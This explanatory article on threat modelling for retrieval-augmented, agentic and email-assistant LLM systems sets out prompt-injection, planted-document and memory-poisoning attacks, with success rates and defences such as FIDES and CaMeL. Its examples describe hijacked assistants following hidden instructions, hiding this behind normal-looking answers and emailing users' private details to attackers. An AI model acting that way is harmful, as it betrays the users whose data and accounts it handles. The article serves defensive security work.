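# Threat modelling for retrieval-augmented, agentic and email-assistant LLM systems

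## What is a threat model, and what does a language model change?

A threat model is a structured list of what the owners of a system want to protect, who might attack it, how, and what the owners will do about it. Engineers try to make one early in the design, because flaws are much harder to fix once other software depends on them. Microsoft developed much of the modern practice between about 1999 and 2012, for programs that follow fixed rules. A large language model (LLM), which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, can give different answers to the same question. Companies now connect LLMs to document stores, mailboxes and payment systems, and the older methods need some adjustment to fit these systems.

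Four questions from Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, organise much of the work:

1. "What are we working on?" The answer is a description of the system that everyone on the team accepts.
2. "What can go wrong?" Here the team lists possible attacks and failures.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Every item on that list needs a decision.
4. "Did we do a good job?" This one comes last, once the decisions are on paper.

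Shostack (2024) defended the exact wording of the four questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. In the first question, "working on" keeps a team to the part it is changing now, whereas "building" could lead it to reopen every old decision. The third question avoids the word "fix" because a team can also accept a risk, transfer it or eliminate it. If a sign-up page collects pictures of identity cards that nobody looks at again, the simplest way to eliminate the risk is to stop collecting them. The fourth question asks whether the work found real problems and whether it was worth the time.

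An online shop can illustrate the remaining terms. An asset is anything worth protecting, such as the card numbers or the stock count. An attacker is anyone who might try to harm an asset. What that person can already do matters, because a stranger with a browser and a dishonest warehouse manager pose different problems. An entry point is a place where an attacker's input gets in, such as the search box or the price list that a supplier uploads each night. A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parts of the system that the owners trust to different degrees, such as the customer's browser and the shop's server.

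Teams usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which has four elements. External entities are people and systems outside the owners' control, such as the customer and the card company. Processes are running code, such as the checkout. Data stores hold information at rest, such as the order database, and data flows are the arrows between the other elements. Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for software developers, calls for such a diagram and a written description of what the application is for. The team then marks the trust boundaries and focuses on the arrows that cross them. Shostack accepts any picture that gets people to agree on what they are working on.

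Many teams answer the second question with STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types developed at Microsoft in 1999. Several authors have since adapted it to language models.

| Threat type | What goes wrong | Example in an online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone pretends to be someone else | A thief logs in with a customer's stolen password |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | A buyer edits the price in the order form before sending it |
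| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and no record proves it | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Someone reads data meant for others | Changing the number in a web address brings up a stranger's order |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unusable | A flood of fake orders brings down the checkout |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | A customer finds an unprotected staff page and approves his own refund |

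In all six examples, the shop's code treats what a customer writes as text, never as instructions. If a customer types "refund all my orders" into the box for delivery notes, the checkout prints it on the label. Once the shop uses a language model, it can't safely assume this, because the model may follow the text as an instruction.

### The parts of an LLM system

The model takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software does the rest. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "you help the accounts department; never reveal salaries". The software puts that prompt, the user's request and anything else the model needs into the context window, the single sequence of text the model reads before producing its next output.

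Much of the other text in the context window comes from retrieval. A retrieval-augmented system searches a document store and copies the passages it finds into the context window. Tools let the model affect the world. A tool is a function, such as searching mail or sending a message, that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a request in a set format. The software then puts the result into the context window. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, reading each result and choosing the next tool until the job seems finished. Some systems also have stored memory, which consists of notes that the software saves in one session and puts back into the context window in a later one, so text that the model reads in one session can influence what it does days later.

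An email assistant may have all of these parts. Its diagram needs more than a single box marked "AI", because the danger lies largely in how text reaches the model and what happens to the model's output. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as its own security boundary, since each step of fetching, rewriting and reusing text rests on an assumption about who wrote it. Microsoft also adds the integrity of the instructions and of the agent's actions to the list of assets.

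### Instructions and data in one stream

Security engineers have dealt with confusion between data and instructions before. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written site runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

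Language models have no equivalent cure. David C explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model receives tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can label some tokens as instructions and others as data, but the labels are more text in the same stream, and only training makes the model respect them. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds a line to his CV that no human reader will notice, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may well do so.

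In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the model will read, so that it acts for the attacker instead of its user. Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, and demonstrated the attack on Bing's chatbot and other systems. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the chat. Indirect injection is the more serious threat because the attacker needs no account or other access to the system. To attack an email assistant, they need only the user's email address. The victim may also not notice the attack. Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026), in a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and two government institutes, stressed that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an agent can follow the planted instructions and then return an answer that looks normal.

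The hijacked assistant is an example of an older problem. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user who had no right to touch that file named it as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for him.

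An email assistant fits the description closely. It can read and send mail because its owner can, and a stranger can use that access by sending it a message. David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because it differs from the classical confused deputy in one important way. Engineers can repair the classical kind, for instance by making each request carry its own permission, so that the compiler writes to the billing file only if the user could have done so. But a model's request to send a message carries no reliable record of who originated it.

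### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish hijack rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. On 3 August, OpenAI updated its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) with results from attacks written by GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of attacks entered directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. The success rate was 3.77% for attacks that arrived through tools, roughly 75 times as high. These indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against the smaller Terra and Luna models, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

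A month later OpenAI released a stronger model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold drop between two models whose system cards are eight weeks apart.

Those rates are for single attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, used 1,810 attacks from its public contests to estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimates were 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, which was tested with its safeguards on.

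Attack success rates have also fallen for Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, across 129 browser scenarios. Gray Swan's 15-attempt attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. That 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% can't be used to rank the models, since the two companies do not appear to have used the same set of attacks.

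Some of the protection comes from safeguards outside the model. For Opus 4.8's browser agent, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 31.5% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic had earlier published a similar comparison for Opus 4.5, in which an attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. A firm that builds its own assistant on one of these models should find out whether the rate with or without safeguards applies to it.

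All of these numbers depend on the strength of the attacker as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on OpenAI's older test of known attacks through connected apps, but GPT-Red still succeeded against it 3.77% of the time. OpenAI also found that human attackers succeeded far less often than GPT-Red against the older GPT-5.1, in 13% of scenarios compared with 84%.

### Train the model or constrain the system?

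One view is that training will make models resistant enough. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (July 2026), called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and found that more exciting than its other scores. There is a reasonable case for this view. An automated attacker such as GPT-Red finds weaknesses faster than people do, developers train the next model against what it finds, and a model that withstands it will probably withstand an ordinary fraudster. Constraints on the system can also make an assistant much less useful, for example if they forbid it from ever sending a message after reading one.

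Few people hold this view without qualification, and OpenAI does not. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported the company's statement that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI hopes to keep reducing the risk through automated attack testing and quick fixes. Its browser agent also asks users to confirm sensitive actions.

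The other view is that designers should assume an attacker can deceive the model, and should limit what the model can then do. David C emphasises deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that blocks an action whatever the model outputs. He endorses the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only the privileges the model's owner would give that party. A company would not let a stranger search its files, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to search them either. He suggests that an LLM may be a poor choice for the job if the business cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

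The disagreement is about how much a low failure rate protects against an attacker who chooses his attacks and can repeat them. A component that fails by accident 0.21% of the time is good enough for many purposes, but an attacker who fails can send another email. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 0.21% of the time, he would have about a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 messages and an even chance in 330. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts are not independent and most attackers are less skilled than GPT-Red. Gray Swan's 15-attempt figures also suggest that repeated attempts help the attacker.

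The best evidence for trusting the model comes from OpenAI's tests of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and whose tasks include handling email. In 100 runs, OpenAI sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, none of which succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red refined a message after each failure, and all 2,638 attempts failed. These results are impressive, but the attack emails within a run are not independent trials, and zero successes in 100 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per run. Human testers did find weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules in response and acknowledged that some known vulnerabilities remained, which typically took a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques to exploit.

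On balance, the figures support the second view wherever the tools can do serious harm. Training plainly works, as the drop from 3.77% to 0.21% shows. But the rates come mostly from developers' own tests, are above zero in most of them, and rise with repeated attempts. The remaining risk may be acceptable for a model that only summarises public documents, but it is hard to see why an owner would rely on the model's judgement alone if it can pay invoices or forward a mailbox. Models can also disclose data without being attacked. In OpenAI's workplace tests, which were made deliberately tricky with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, Astra disclosed data it should not have in 4.5% of cases, even with its confirmation policy in place. A hard limit on where the assistant can send data would stop many of those mistakes too.

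## Where are the trust boundaries in an LLM system?

Before a team can limit where an assistant sends data, it has to know where the data came from and what handled it. A data-flow diagram can show this if it includes the components inside the AI system instead of drawing the system as a single box.

*Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a 2023 post by the security consultant GTKlondike for the AI Village (a community of AI security researchers), has a simple diagram to start from, with four elements: external sources of text such as users, websites and emails; the model; the functions the model can call; and private data. A trust boundary separates the model from each of the other three. The boundary with external sources applies in both directions, because someone who controls what the model reads can partly control what it writes back to the user. The diagram's main weakness is that it treats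 private data only as something to protect. None of the post's seven vulnerabilities involves a malicious document already in the company's own files.

Microsoft's current guidance for agents, *Reference data flows and threat models for security evaluations*, follows a request through the system instead. The user's prompt enters as raw data. An orchestrator, which may be a model or ordinary code, works out what the user wants and chooses a response, repeating the process if it lacks context. To summarise someone's emails, for example, it needs a tool call that matches the user's identity to the right mailbox. Microsoft treats every step as a possible boundary. Following the request shows the loop, which is only implied in GTKlondike's diagram, but treating every step as a possible boundary gives a team less help in deciding which ones matter. It makes sense to combine Microsoft's loop with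 GTKlondike's method of listing threats one boundary at a time.

### Drawing the diagram

The following procedure combines the two:

1. Draw each source of text separately. Schneider, in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, distinguishes retrieved documents, emails, replies from outside services and descriptions of tools, because they deserve different amounts of trust.
2. Draw the code that assembles the context window as its own process, apart from the model. According to Microsoft, many teams find that AI systems fail in the gaps between components more often than at the obvious boundaries.
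3. Follow the model's output to everything that reads it, including the user's screen.
4. Add whatever outlasts the session, such as the document index and saved memory, with separate arrows for writing and reading.
5. Next to each arrow, note who could have written the content and who may read it. Mark a trust boundary wherever either answer changes.
6. Write down the assumptions. GTKlondike assumed that the application checks who may use the model, but that nothing checks the model's requests to internal components.

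A retrieval-augmented assistant might answer staff questions from a company wiki and customers' support tickets. An ingestion program copies the documents, splits them into passages and saves the passages in an index, a database that finds passages by meaning. When an employee asks a question, the retriever picks the closest passages and the assembly code puts them into the context window. The model writes an answer, and the employee's browser displays it.

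Under step 5, ingestion is a trust boundary because customers write the tickets and staff write the wiki. The ingestion program should store each passage with its author and permitted readers, since these details are hard to reconstruct once all the passages are in one index. The retriever is another boundary because it can usually read the whole index even though the employee can't. The display is also a boundary because a browser acts on some of the text it receives.

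A tool-using agent has all of these parts plus a loop through its tools. A tool call may fetch text from the open web and return it to the same context window that holds the user's instructions, so untrusted text can enter on any turn. Memory creates a similar but slower loop, since stored text can return to the context window later.

### Five boundaries that an ordinary diagram misses

*PHANTOM-B*, a Shostack + Associates whitepaper, argues that data-flow diagrams need no extension to cover LLMs. Boxes and arrows can indeed represent everything below, but teams can easily overlook these five boundaries because they lie inside one box or between two points in time.

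*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent's software keeps a list of messages, each marked as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. The diagram should show the context window as a box with a compartment for each source. Since the model may ignore the marks, a team has to put its controls before the context is assembled or after the model produces its output.

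A trust boundary separates the model's output from whatever interprets it. A browser may run a script in the model's answer, a code runner will execute a program the model wrote, and the agent's software will carry out a tool request. GTKlondike recommends treating all of this output as untrusted, much as a website treats a form filled in by a stranger. One answer can reach several interpreters, and each needs its own arrow on the diagram and its own check.

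There is a trust boundary between users who share an index. If the retriever has access to everything, an engineer who asks about pay may receive a passage from the personnel files. Telling the model to keep salaries secret is a poor remedy, because the model has no built-in way to determine who may see what. The retriever should apply the user's permissions before any passage enters the context window. A passage that one user added can also influence the answer another user gets.

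There is a trust boundary between the current session and later ones, because text saved in memory often loses the record of where it came from. A sentence from a stranger's email can reappear weeks later as a note in the assistant's memory, where it looks as if the user had approved it. *Every Component Passed Review*, a slide deck from the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, treats memory as a separate zone and marks a trust boundary at every hand-off between zones. In practice, the system needs to save each note's origin along with its text.

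**The agent and other agents or servers.** Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which separate servers provide tools and data. An MCP server also supplies descriptions of its tools, which enter the context window before the agent has used the tools. When one agent delegates work to another, the receiving agent usually treats the message as an instruction from its user, even if the sending agent copied part of it from a web page. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this boundary laundering.

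### The trust-label rule

Once the diagram shows where text comes from, the team needs to decide how far to trust the model's output. A simple rule is to treat the whole output as only as trustworthy as the least trusted text in the context window, and as confidential as the most confidential text there. The rule applies to the whole output because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced which words.

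Costa and colleagues give every piece of data a trust label that records who could have written it and who may read it. When a model reads n pieces with labels ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ, its output gets the label ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ, where ⊔ ("join") combines two labels by taking the union of the writers and the intersection of the readers. Adding text can therefore never make the output more trusted or less restricted.

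Suppose Maya, who works in finance, asks her assistant to answer a supplier's question about a contract. The context window has four segments:

| Segment | Possible writers | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers | Yes | Anyone |
| Maya's request | Maya | Yes | Anyone |
| Internal note on the contract | Finance staff | Yes | Maya and Tom |
| Supplier's email | Supplier | No | Maya and the supplier |
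| **Model's output** | All of the above | **No** | **Maya only** |

Costa and colleagues suggest two policies that ordinary code can check before each tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if the request for it is trusted, and it may send information only to people who are permitted to read it. A reply to the supplier fails both checks, because the email makes the request untrusted and the internal note restricts the result to Maya and Tom. Leaving out either the email or the note would fix only one of these failures. Maya can still read the draft and send it herself.

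### Does everything end up untrusted?

Simply adding labels to an existing agent leaves it unable to do much useful work, because it reads something untrusted within its first few steps and the rule restricts it from then on. Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications, along with attacks hidden in the data. With GPT-4o, the share of Slack tasks completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

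Their own system, FIDES, avoids much of this damage by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the part that chooses the next tool. When a tool returns an email body, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still have the software send the email to a colleague without reading it. If the task calls for a summary, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads the email, and its answer goes into another variable.

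Some tasks require the planner to know what the email contains. For example, it can't decide whether to create a calendar entry until it knows whether somebody asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes or no and reveal only that answer to the planner. An attacker can still cause the wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot contain a new instruction. The AgentDojo tests did not use this feature.

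Costa and colleagues report the following completion rates with GPT-4o when no attack was present:

| AgentDojo suite | No defence | Labels and policies added to a basic agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

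In the tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, which the team inspected and judged to be harmless.) With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables was not enough alone. The zero is less impressive than it looks because the team labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a real owner has no list of attacks to work from.

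The drop in task completion is large, but part of it comes from the model's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate in the travel suite rose from 41% to 68%. Other tasks fail because the policy is working as intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do whatever it says, which is what an attacker would like it to do. Such tasks were rarer in the office suite, which is encouraging for an email assistant. The planner needed to see the data to choose its next step in only 5% of office tasks, against 43.8% in banking.

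### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps the planner further from the data. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python before any untrusted text arrives. A special interpreter runs the program and calls a quarantined model whenever a step needs to extract something from an email or document.

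*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, explains that the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. A policy allows or denies each tool call based on the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add steps the planner didn't write.

This alone defeats many attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking suite required a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed. For instance, a plan to pay a bill already includes a payment, so the attacker only has to change the account number. Stopping those attacks depends on the tags and policies.

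Later tests confirm that CaMeL blocks nearly every attack in the benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, and *Kairos* (2026) reports overall attack success rates between 0% and 0.4% for three models. But in the SecureClaw test, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). Developers of a rival defence ran that test and needed adapters to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, so the figure may slightly understate how many tasks CaMeL can complete.

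CaMeL's policies seem to cause much of its drop in task completion. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking suite without its policies, it completed 66.7% of tasks with one model and 70.8% with another. With policies on, both fell to 37.5%. A stronger model can't fix this, because many of the tasks require data flows that the policies forbid.

A better remedy is to let the planner approve particular exceptions before it has seen any untrusted text. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, does this and completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever bill was in a file and the attacker had replaced the file, so no label could have distinguished the false bill from a real one.

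### Where the labels fail

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tagging. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the bank balance is below some threshold. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program makes that change. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and the variable stays marked as public even though its value reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would presumably need the planner to write code like this, so the leak is harder to exploit than an ordinary injection. But it shows that a tagging system can have flaws that a benchmark of attacks won't reveal.

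FIDES has a related limit, which Costa and colleagues acknowledge. It tracks data passed directly into a tool call, but the choice and order of calls can also reveal information. If an agent emails the bank only when the balance is low, anyone who sees that an email was sent can infer that the balance is low. Blocking this kind of leak completely would rule out most useful behaviour.

Neither system's guarantee covers text that is mislabelled from the start. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt among the design's gaps, and a user can easily paste a stranger's text into a request. Delegation between agents causes the same problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three agents separately with CaMeL and asked the lead agent to send Julie a Slack summary of job applicants. One applicant's record contained a planted instruction. The lead agent never exposed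 the instruction to its own planner, but its program pasted the summary into a message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the two channels. The attacks were not very strong, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. The case for the fix therefore rests more on how it works than on the drop from 0.2% to zero.

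These tests ran without policies, so they measure only the performance lost by separating the planner from the data. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The two-channel repair reduced completion for those two models by less than one further point. The loss from separation therefore seems to shrink as models improve.

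*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the CaMeL design to agents that operate a desktop. Their plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. Something on the screen may influence the decision at each branch, so a fixed plan constrains an attacker less than it does in a short email task.

Policies also have to cover the right threats. *APPA* (2026) tested two configurations of FIDES on a different benchmark, and between 5.0% and 30.8% of attacks succeeded under its "chaos" prompts. These results may not hold for other policies. A team that adopts such a system still has to decide, for every tool, which writers may influence a call and which readers may see the result.

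## Which inputs can an attacker write?

To decide which writers may influence a tool call, a team has to know who the writers are. It can record this in a source register, a table with one row for each kind of text that reaches the model. The rows come from the arrows on the data-flow diagram, and each row answers four questions:

1. Who can write to it? This includes anyone whose words can end up there indirectly. If support staff paste customers' complaints into the company wiki, customers can write to the wiki.
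2. Does it reach the model without any act by the user? An assistant that sorts mail overnight reads a stranger's message before its owner wakes up. If the assistant reads only what its owner asks about, the attacker has to wait for the right request.
3. Does it persist? A web page affects an agent only when the agent visits it, but a passage in an index can affect every later question that brings it up.
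4. Does it still carry a record of its origin when the model reads it? A policy that depends on trust labels can't work on text that has lost them.

The table below gives typical answers for an assistant that can read mail, files and web pages. Many depend on settings, so each team has to check them against its own system.

| Input | Who can write it? | Does it reach the model without the user? | Does it persist? | Does it keep a record of its origin? |
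|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Yes, if the assistant processes new mail | Until someone deletes them | Partly: senders can fake a name, and an attachment may have another author |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send one | Yes, if the calendar adds them automatically | Until someone deletes the event | Usually the organiser |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Yes, if the agent chooses its own pages | On the site, where they can change between visits | The address, but often not the author of a comment |
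| Shared documents | Anyone with editing rights | When a search finds them | Yes | The file's owner, but rarely the author of each paragraph |
| Support tickets | Any customer | Yes, if the assistant sorts new tickets | Yes, if the archive is searchable | Until somebody copies the text elsewhere |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the data that the tool fetches, and whoever runs the tool | Yes, during the agent's loop | Usually for one session | The tool, but often not the writer |
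| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | Yes, once the owner connects the tool | Until the owner removes the tool | The server, if the software records it |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the assistant had read when it saved the note | Often, at the start of each session | Yes | Usually not |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent and anyone whose text it read | Yes | Usually for one session | The sending agent, but often not the original writer |

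The column on writers needs the most care. A trusted tool can return untrusted text, as when a search of the owner's mailbox returns emails from strangers. The register should therefore name the people who write the data as well as the company that makes the tool. It should also cover every field, because the sender of an email chooses the display name, subject line and attachment names as well as the body, and all of these may enter the context window.

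Insiders belong in the register too. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI red team, describes an assistant that helps with performance reviews by drawing on a store of feedback from colleagues. If the permissions let an employee add entries about himself, he can fill the store with praise and get a better review than he deserves.

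### Planted documents

An attacker can plant a passage in a document store and leave it there until somebody asks the right question. The attack works only if the retriever picks that passage out of everything else in the store and the passage then changes the model's answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed to meet these two conditions. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. In the harder version of the attack, he can't see the store, query the model or use the retriever. He has GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, then puts the question in front of it so that the retriever rates the passage as a close match.

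The team tested this on 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark with a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They planted five passages per question, and the retriever passed the five closest matches to the model. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The rate was 99% on the HotpotQA benchmark and 91% on another benchmark with 8.8 million web passages.

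Zou and colleagues also tested the two halves of the planted text, the question and the false passage, separately. On Natural Questions, the retriever always picked the text that contained only the question, but this text produced the false answer just 3% of the time. The false passages alone made up 48% of the retrieved text and succeeded 69% of the time. Both halves therefore helped on this benchmark, but on HotpotQA the false passages succeeded every time without the question. An attacker may therefore be able to get a plausible false passage on the right topic to the model without adding the question.

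These results have limits because the attacker knew the exact wording of each question, every question had a short factual answer, and the models are now old. Getting text into the store may be the easier part of the attack. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and a company's support archive accepts text from any customer. The defences Zou and colleagues tried were insufficient. These included rephrasing the question and filtering out passages to which a language model assigns low probability. Such a filter has little to detect when a language model wrote the passage.

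Later work reduced the number of passages the attacker needs. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker often can't plant enough text to outnumber the true passages. Its attack, CorruptRAG, uses one passage per question. The passage presents the true answer as out of date, which exploits models' tendency to trust recent information. In a second version, a language model rewrites the passage as a coherent false fact, which can also affect answers to related questions.

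*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared many such attacks in one setting. On Natural Questions, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded 89% and 88% of the time, and PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time. PoisonedRAG's own paper reported 97% on the same benchmark, so a team shouldn't expect any published rate to carry over to its own system. Comparisons can be uneven even when every attack uses the same number of passages. *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits each attack to one document per question, but acknowledges that the documents differ in length and that some attacks rely more on a language model to write them.

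An attacker who wants to plant an instruction instead of a false fact may struggle to get it retrieved, because an instruction to forward someone's files doesn't resemble the questions that employees ask. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that natural questions rarely retrieve planted instructions that haven't been adapted for retrieval. Their attack adds a short fragment that gets the text retrieved, whatever the instruction says. It worked against both retrieval-augmented systems and agents, and the defences they tried were insufficient to keep the malicious text out. The size of the store may therefore protect it from a careless attacker, but a threat model shouldn't rely on size to stop a skilled one.

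### Why the poisoned share of a store says little

The share of the store that an attacker controls can understate the risk. In the PoisonedRAG test on Natural Questions, the five passages planted for a question made up about 0.0002% of the store but 96% of what the model read when somebody asked that question.

Because the retriever chooses which passages the model reads, the planted share of those passages can differ from the planted share of the store. Suppose a store has D honest passages and n planted ones, and the retriever passes k passages to the model, of which m are planted. The planted share is n/(D + n) in the store and m/k in what the model reads. Adding a million honest passages about other subjects makes the first share much smaller and leaves the second unchanged. Only honest passages that match the question better than the planted ones can reduce m.

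A planted passage often has few relevant passages to compete with. Zhang and colleagues looked at the top five results for 50 questions from Natural Questions, with no attack present, and found that most questions had fewer than three relevant passages. A company's store may hold even fewer on the facts that matter most. For example, only one document may give a new supplier's bank details, so a planted passage would compete with just one true passage.

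Researchers now tend to measure what reaches the model. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) uses stores of 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages and reports what fraction of planted passages appear among the top results. Even this measure can understate the danger of a planted instruction. Other documents may contradict a false fact, but legitimate documents rarely contain anything that contradicts an instruction to send a file somewhere.

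A team can list the questions whose wrong answers would do the most harm, then check who can add text to the index used to answer each one and how many reliable passages would compete with that text for retrieval. This is more useful than estimating the poisoned share of the index. For these questions, it would help to keep a separate index of documents that only a few people can edit, provided that nobody copies outside text into it.

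### Stored memory

Memory is harder to protect than an ordinary document store because the assistant writes to it. An attacker with no direct access to the memory can still add text to it by emailing text that the assistant then saves.

Bryan and colleagues tested this on a GPT-4o email assistant that could decide what to remember. The attacker sent one email with an instruction to copy correspondence about the company's internal code to an outside address, and the assistant saved the instruction as a fact. The team then sent ordinary emails, including ten about internal code that called for a reply. The assistant forwarded the correspondence in four of those ten cases.

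In the other six, the assistant had not looked at its memory. When the team changed the system prompt to make it search its memory before replying, the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%. An owner might well make the same change to get better replies. The planted note had no noticeable effect on unrelated emails, so the owner would have had little reason to suspect anything. The test covered only ten emails and one older model, but it shows how a reasonable improvement can make an attack more reliable.

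*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, also on a simulated email assistant. The attacker can only send email. When the user asks about their inbox, the assistant reads the attacker's message, which puts a hidden instruction in its memory. When the user later mentions a sensitive subject, such as their health or taxes, the assistant emails what they said to the attacker. The team counted an attack as successful only if the attacker received all the personal details.

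A program wrote the attack emails. In each of up to 40 rounds, a language model produced eight variants, the program tried them on the assistant, and a second model scored them and suggested improvements. The team then tested the best email on cases the program had not seen, with 60 runs for each combination of model, memory and defence. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, its tools and its type of memory.

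After the assistant read the malicious email, the user had 100 harmless sessions before raising a sensitive subject. These are the success rates with no defence:

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of notes that the assistant keeps | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts that a second model extracts from conversations | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| A searchable index of past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
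| Recent conversations kept in the context window | 100% | 60% | 35% |

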